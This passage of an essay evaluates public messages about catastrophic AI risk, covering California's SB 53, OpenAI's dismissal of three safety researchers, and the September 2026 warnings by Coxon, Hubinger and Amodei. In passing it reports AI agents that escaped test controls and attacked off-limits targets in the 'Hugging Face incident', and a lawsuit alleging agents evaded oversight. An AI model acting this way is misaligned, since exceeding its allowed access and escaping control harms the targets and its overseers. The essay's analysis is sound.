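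Companies write a prospectus for people deciding whether to buy shares. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs to know how often the system fails and who will repair it. To find out from a prospectus, the hospital would have to search hundreds of pages about lawsuits and competition, and it might not find either answer.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, forbids AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage that risk. This covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety plans.

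The rule exempts a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believed an absurd claim would not be exempt. The exemption protects honest mistakes if they were reasonable, which matters because punishing every wrong forecast would encourage companies to say nothing.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of what they take in each year. The law also bars smaller developers of the most advanced models from misleading the public, but sets no penalty for them. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for good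 faith while revising the bill. The analysis lists Anthropic among the supporters, but supporting a law with such small penalties is only weak evidence of sincerity.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
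- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The rule usually doesn't cover false statements about biased hiring software or about a chatbot that harms users one at a time, though advertising or fraud laws may. It also doesn't apply to campaigners, journalists, officials, investors or companies that don't develop the most advanced models.

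People disagree about whether the rule encourages companies to stay silent. In comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader notes that companies already have reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replies that penalizing dishonesty is worthwhile as long as the law also requires companies to say something detailed. SB 53 does require public reports on released models, but companies send their assessments of the risk from models they use internally to a state office, which keeps them confidential.

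That gap is serious because the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's internal testing. The law requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but most break-ins that injure nobody and cause less than $1 billion in damage don't qualify. One exception is a break-in in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

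The lawsuit against OpenAI shows that older laws can also apply to safety claims. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it takes such behavior seriously and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected official who may gain from suing an unpopular company, and his claims are still allegations.

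### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company's employees may be the only people who know what its reports leave out. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning by current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the case became public on October 1, 2026. The company first said that they had violated its protocols, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying this, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

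Chan reports both sides. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. The letter said that Balesni, who was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

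Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a reasonable rule while trying to make AI safer, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. OpenAI also has good reason to protect some information, because details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Outsiders could judge the case better if they knew which rule the three had allegedly broken and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees outside the safety teams.

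The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking, whether or not OpenAI intended that. The three said they feared this had already begun. If 100 employees are worried about a model and fear of dismissal reduces the number who say so publicly from 10 to 2, outsiders may think that concern has fallen when it hasn't. Silence from a company's employees is therefore weak evidence of safety unless they can speak without risking their jobs.

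SB 53 protects only those employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law, or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

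The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to the analysis for the California Assembly. Other California laws protect some reports by employees, but a researcher who wants to tell an evaluator about a dangerous test result can't rely on this law. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list, with rules for handling secrets. Companies could do much of this by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators without asking permission.

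## Public messages about AI judged by the criteria

A speaker with honest motives who breaks no law can still leave the public badly informed, so readers also need a way to judge the message itself. The table lists seven criteria. People who want messages to inform, people who want them to produce action, and people who want those at risk to help define the risk all accept the first three criteria but disagree about the other four.

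| Criterion | Question to ask | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, supported claim | What might happen, by when, and on what grounds? | All three views |
| Relevance | Could this change something the audience decides? | All three views |
| Disclosed interests | What does the speaker gain if people believe it? | All three views |
| Uncertainty and evidence quality | How far do informed people disagree, and how good is the evidence? | Supporters of informing and of participation; some campaigners fear it weakens a warning |
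| Fair coverage of harms | Does the message play down other dangers or the benefits? | Supporters of informing and of participation; campaigners often pick one harm |
| Adequate recommendation | Who should do what, at what cost and with what effect? | Campaigners require one; the others also accept a message that lays out options or only describes the risk |
| Room for public judgment | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Supporters of informing and of participation; campaigners are divided |

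How many of the criteria a message can meet depends on its genre. A short warning doesn't need to explain what causes a threat, but a full report should. A short message is adequate if what it includes is accurate and interested readers can easily find the rest.

### A sentence for signature

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

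The sentence gives no probability, time frame or cause, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50 percent. The center explained that it kept the sentence short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and it wanted to open up discussion. Adding dates and causes would have driven away some of the people whose signatures drew news coverage.

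The 2023 Statement on AI Risk describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't specify what any government should do. The two comparisons suggest different responses, since countries handle nuclear weapons with treaties and inspectors, and pandemics with hospitals and vaccines.

Someone who wants messages to inform could accept the one-sentence 2023 statement as something for people to sign, because readers could see who had signed and where they worked, but would consider it a poor explanation. A campaigner would value the attention it won and regret that it gave supporters nothing to do. Supporters of public participation would object that scientists and executives had ranked the world's dangers without mentioning the harm AI was already doing, though they could credit the statement with leaving the remedy open.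 It was news in 2023 that such people would sign, but that evidence is now old and there is better evidence to cite.

### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He had spent three years on pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they expected rivals to be less careful.

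Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe, which an insider is well placed to report. Colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger called him correct, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, calling the account "broadly accurate". But a few people at one company can't speak for everyone who builds AI. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks a substantial group at the leading companies holds similar views, but isn't sure it is a majority.

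The sentence doesn't explain why anyone should share the belief. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon showed no emails, named no project that could be shut down and proposed no law. That is a lot to ask of a resignation post, since publishing internal emails could lead to a lawsuit. It is fairer to object to his claim that no other human activity is as dangerous. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* gave two counterexamples, greenhouse gas emissions and a war being fought by the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. To rank AI above these, Coxon would need to estimate the danger of each.

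Coxon did better on disclosing his interests. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his first shares, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Lambert adds that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. That is normal practice and doesn't make the warning less true, though readers might have thought the post was spontaneous.

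Coxon mainly asked other researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* also quotes a statement, apparently his, that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He gave ordinary readers less help. When a friend who reports on the arts asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, Forlini could find no answer in the post.

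Hubinger's reply is a more complete claim. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low, but feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. He specified the event, the period and the cause, and made clear that the estimate was his own. He didn't explain how he reached the figure or give an upper limit.

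Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which AI researchers' typical answer to a question about losing control of AI was also 10 percent. But that question set no deadline and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so Hubinger's claim is far more alarming.

A supporter of informing would rate Hubinger's reply above Coxon's post, but would want reasons from both. A campaigner would rate Coxon's post very high on attracting attention and low on telling the public how to help. Supporters of participation would be glad that insiders had publicly expressed fears that, according to Coxon, their colleagues held privately. They would also notice that Coxon had appealed mainly to company staff, although everyone else would share the danger.

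### How the warning changed as it spread

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centers had prepared the public for Coxon's message. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

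Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by reporting that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had used that timeframe. Hubinger's ten-year period runs until September 2036, and the third researcher, Samuel Marks, had written that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years.

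Two headlines then replaced the decade with a single year, 2030. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) explained below its headline that the year was the blogger's own interpretation. The headline on Forlini's article also presented Coxon's report of what developers believe as Coxon's own claim. Both headlines kept some sign of doubt, "potential" in one and "could" in the other, but a year is easier to remember than a qualifier. If people are still alive on January 1, 2031, many will say that the prediction failed, though Coxon never predicted extinction by then.

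Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* went further and described the statements as a threat. An accurate description would have taken no more space. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, for example, reported in one sentence that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

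Politicians reacted within about two days. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) uses the early COVID-19 pandemic to show what can go wrong when alarm comes before a plan. American governors quickly received broad emergency powers, but it took months to work out which businesses were essential and when they could reopen, and the loudest voices dominated in the meantime.

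On September 21, members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI criticized the tone of the debate. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP report, quotes three of them. Joelle Barral, asked about Coxon and others, said that scientists should work out what is known and what isn't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The journalist Maria Ressa complained that people talk as if AI risk were either the end of everything or unimportant. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and warned that anyone who shouts invites others to shout back.

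Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in keeping the public calm, and AFP rightly mentioned her job. There is less reason to suspect Bengio of wanting to reassure people, since he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He also asked for discussion of how severe the risks are, so he objected more to the volume of the warnings than to their subject.

The panel's criticism fits another message in the same report better than it fits Coxon's. An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication, which gives readers who believe it no reason to do anything.

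### Amodei's essay and the critics who found it weak

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

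This claim includes an event, a period, a cause and an incident that readers can look up. It doesn't include a probability, and it will be hard to check because, if no such event has happened by September 2027, Amodei can say that AI agents were capable of it and that better safeguards stopped them. He could have predicted something that outsiders can score, such as agents seizing most of the machines in a sealed copy of a large network.

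He is clearer about why he changed his mind. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that an extra year or two spent studying current models would be worthwhile. Someone who disagrees can dispute that step without guessing his reasons.

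Amodei also describes what people could lose if AI came too slowly. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This hopeful forecast deserves the same caution as the frightening one.

The essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other two depend on people Amodei doesn't control, and a voter who wants to help learns little from either of those steps.

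Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, calls the plan vague. She argues that if Amodei agrees with Coxon, as he said in television interviews, he should halt Anthropic's riskiest research, especially on AI that can build its own successors. She notes that leading biologists called a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. She also thinks Anthropic could stay extremely valuable by helping businesses use the models it already has. Häggström had compared the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in fog, but after Amodei's follow-up essay he decided that slowing to 85 was a closer comparison.

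These critics reject the remedy more than the description of the danger. Olson's argument also depends on a halt at Anthropic making people safer even if its rivals carried on. Amodei's essay already contains the reply he repeated in November, about lost benefits and authoritarian states. Readers can weigh that reply against Olson's proposal, so the essay does reasonably well as a recommendation even if its plan turns out to be too weak.

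Parra-Orlandoni offers a reason why Amodei's essay satisfied so few people. People who hear of a danger ask what must never happen and who is to blame, while people who hear of a risk ask how likely it is and who manages it. Amodei warns of catastrophe but then proposes evaluators, which addresses the questions people ask about risk. Careful speakers can have this problem too. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" somewhat more likely, though still unlikely. Much of the audience dismissed him, and people now remember the phrase better than the analysis.

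Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse him of hype and of seeking rules that suit his company. Karpf observes that readers who already trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in the essay, while others will see a sales pitch. A plain account of how each step would affect Anthropic's competitors would give both groups something to check.

Readers who want messages to inform would probably rate the essay highest among the September warnings and still ask for a probability. Campaigners who want a halt would judge it inadequate, though it could be useful to those who want slower development. Supporters of participation would welcome Amodei's statement that society must have a say in how AI is used, but they would ask why a company head should draft the plan and which decisions he would leave to the public.

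### Telling people to relax

Reassuring messages have to meet the same criteria. On September 11, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), responded to that month's warnings in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*. He cautioned that people who blindly believe talk of extinction will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval. A week later, Sharp (2026) went further in *Some of All Fears*, writing that everyone needed to relax a bit.

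Sharp's best arguments are about specific dangers. He writes that making a biological weapon is very hard in practice, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people to act, and that most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network. Readers can check each of these claims, but each addresses only one route to disaster, and only in part. For example, a bank with perfect backups can restore its records after an attack, but its customers may still be unable to pay for food that week.

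Sharp also writes only that he is "not at all clear" that AI agents will have bad intentions of their own or that people would be helpless against them. Amodei's warning doesn't depend on malice, since he feared agents that pursue a task with fanatical devotion. And someone who is unsure whether a danger exists has a reason to investigate it, and needs a further argument before telling others to relax.

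Sharp's strongest evidence against Amodei is a record of false alarms. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers considered the language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and it now looks harmless. Sharp also cites Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs within one to five years, but that can't count as a false alarm until 2030.

Elsewhere Sharp writes that "some people are just crazy" and describes AI leaders as "jittery and off-putting and profoundly secular", but neither remark helps a reader decide whether their claims are true.

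Other skeptics met the criteria better. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he explains why he doubts that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. He argues that models excel at mathematics and programming but remain weak at intuition and creativity, and still depend on slow human organizations. He takes cyberattacks on infrastructure seriously, wants AI companies to be more open, and says he feels exposed as a supporter of freely available models. A commenter replied that the Hugging Face agents had already shown a loss of control without any self-improvement, and had known the target was off limits.

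In UW News' *UW researchers respond to recent concerns over AI risk* (2026), University of Washington computer scientist Noah Smith neither dismissed an incident involving AI agents nor accepted the alarm about it. He said the public had heard that the beast got out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. To judge the risk, readers can ask what tools, permissions and safeguards the agents had.

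Someone who thinks public messages should inform people would credit Sharp for making arguments that readers can check, and fault him for the insults and for offering no estimate. Campaigners worried about extinction would fail the column because it urges people to do nothing, though someone who fears panic might rate it well. Supporters of public participation would like his advice not to defer to AI companies, but would be less pleased that he wants people to dismiss the warnings instead of discussing them and deciding for themselves.

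### A report by scientists

The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks this creates, and ways to manage them. Bengio led the work, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations backed it. The report covers risks ranging from criminal misuse and unreliable systems to effects on jobs, which shows readers that extinction is not the only danger.

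The report describes a disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe. According to the report, AI systems showed early signs of the abilities involved, but not enough to cause loss of control. The report gives no overall probability of catastrophe, which is defensible when the evidence is this thin.

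The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. This is close to Collingridge's problem. The report doesn't recommend policies, leaving governments to resolve the dilemma.

People who want messages to inform would rate the report above the other messages. Campaigners would point out that few voters will read about 200 pages that give them nothing to do. Supporters of participation would approve of the range of harms covered and countries involved, but would note that experts still chose the questions.

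The report's weakness is that it predates the break-ins of summer 2026, so its judgment of what AI systems can do needs revision. The same team published two shorter updates in late 2025, between the first full report and the second. An update for the general public within weeks of the Hugging Face incident would have given journalists a better source to quote than a resignation post.

### Hubinger's warning rewritten

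Coxon's post is hard to rewrite because its best-known lines don't include his own estimate. Hubinger's reply, about 50 words long, is a better candidate. The version below keeps Hubinger's estimate, his view of present models and his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The shareholding, the proposed law and the finding that would lower the estimate are invented, because only Hubinger could supply the real ones.

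> I lead alignment science at Anthropic and own shares in the company. I think there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within the next ten years. This is my own judgment, based on an argument because nothing like this has happened. Many researchers think the risk is much lower. Today's models don't worry me much. I'm afraid that AI will soon build better AI faster than we learn to control it, and we don't yet have a plan for controlling it. This summer, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Nobody was hurt, but the companies' precautions failed. I would lower my estimate if we could reliably tell what a model's goals are. I want the government to require outside approval before companies let AI design its successors. I think that would reduce the risk, though I can't say by how much. It could also delay new medicines, and you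 may think the delay isn't worth it. If you agree with me, I hope you'll tell your representatives in Congress.

Readers of this version can see what the speaker fears, how good the evidence is and what the speaker stands to gain. They can also judge the estimate and the law separately. This version gives one person's view, whereas Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, and readers couldn't tell how many people "we" included.

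The rewritten message is more than three times as long, so fewer people will finish it or pass it on. It has also lost the bluntness of an insider telling the world that a colleague is right. Campaigners might cut the sentence about researchers who see less risk, and nobody has tested whether keeping it would reduce the number of people who act. Supporters of participation might ask for a line about present harms, but a message about one danger doesn't have to list the others unless it ranks that danger above them, as Coxon's did.

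Journalists would probably quote only the 10 percent. The speaker can prepare for that by posting a shorter version with a link to the full one:

> I think there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Many researchers think the risk is much lower, and today's models don't worry me much. My reasons, and what I'd like Congress to do, are at this link.

This is shorter than Hubinger's own reply, and a newspaper could print all of it.
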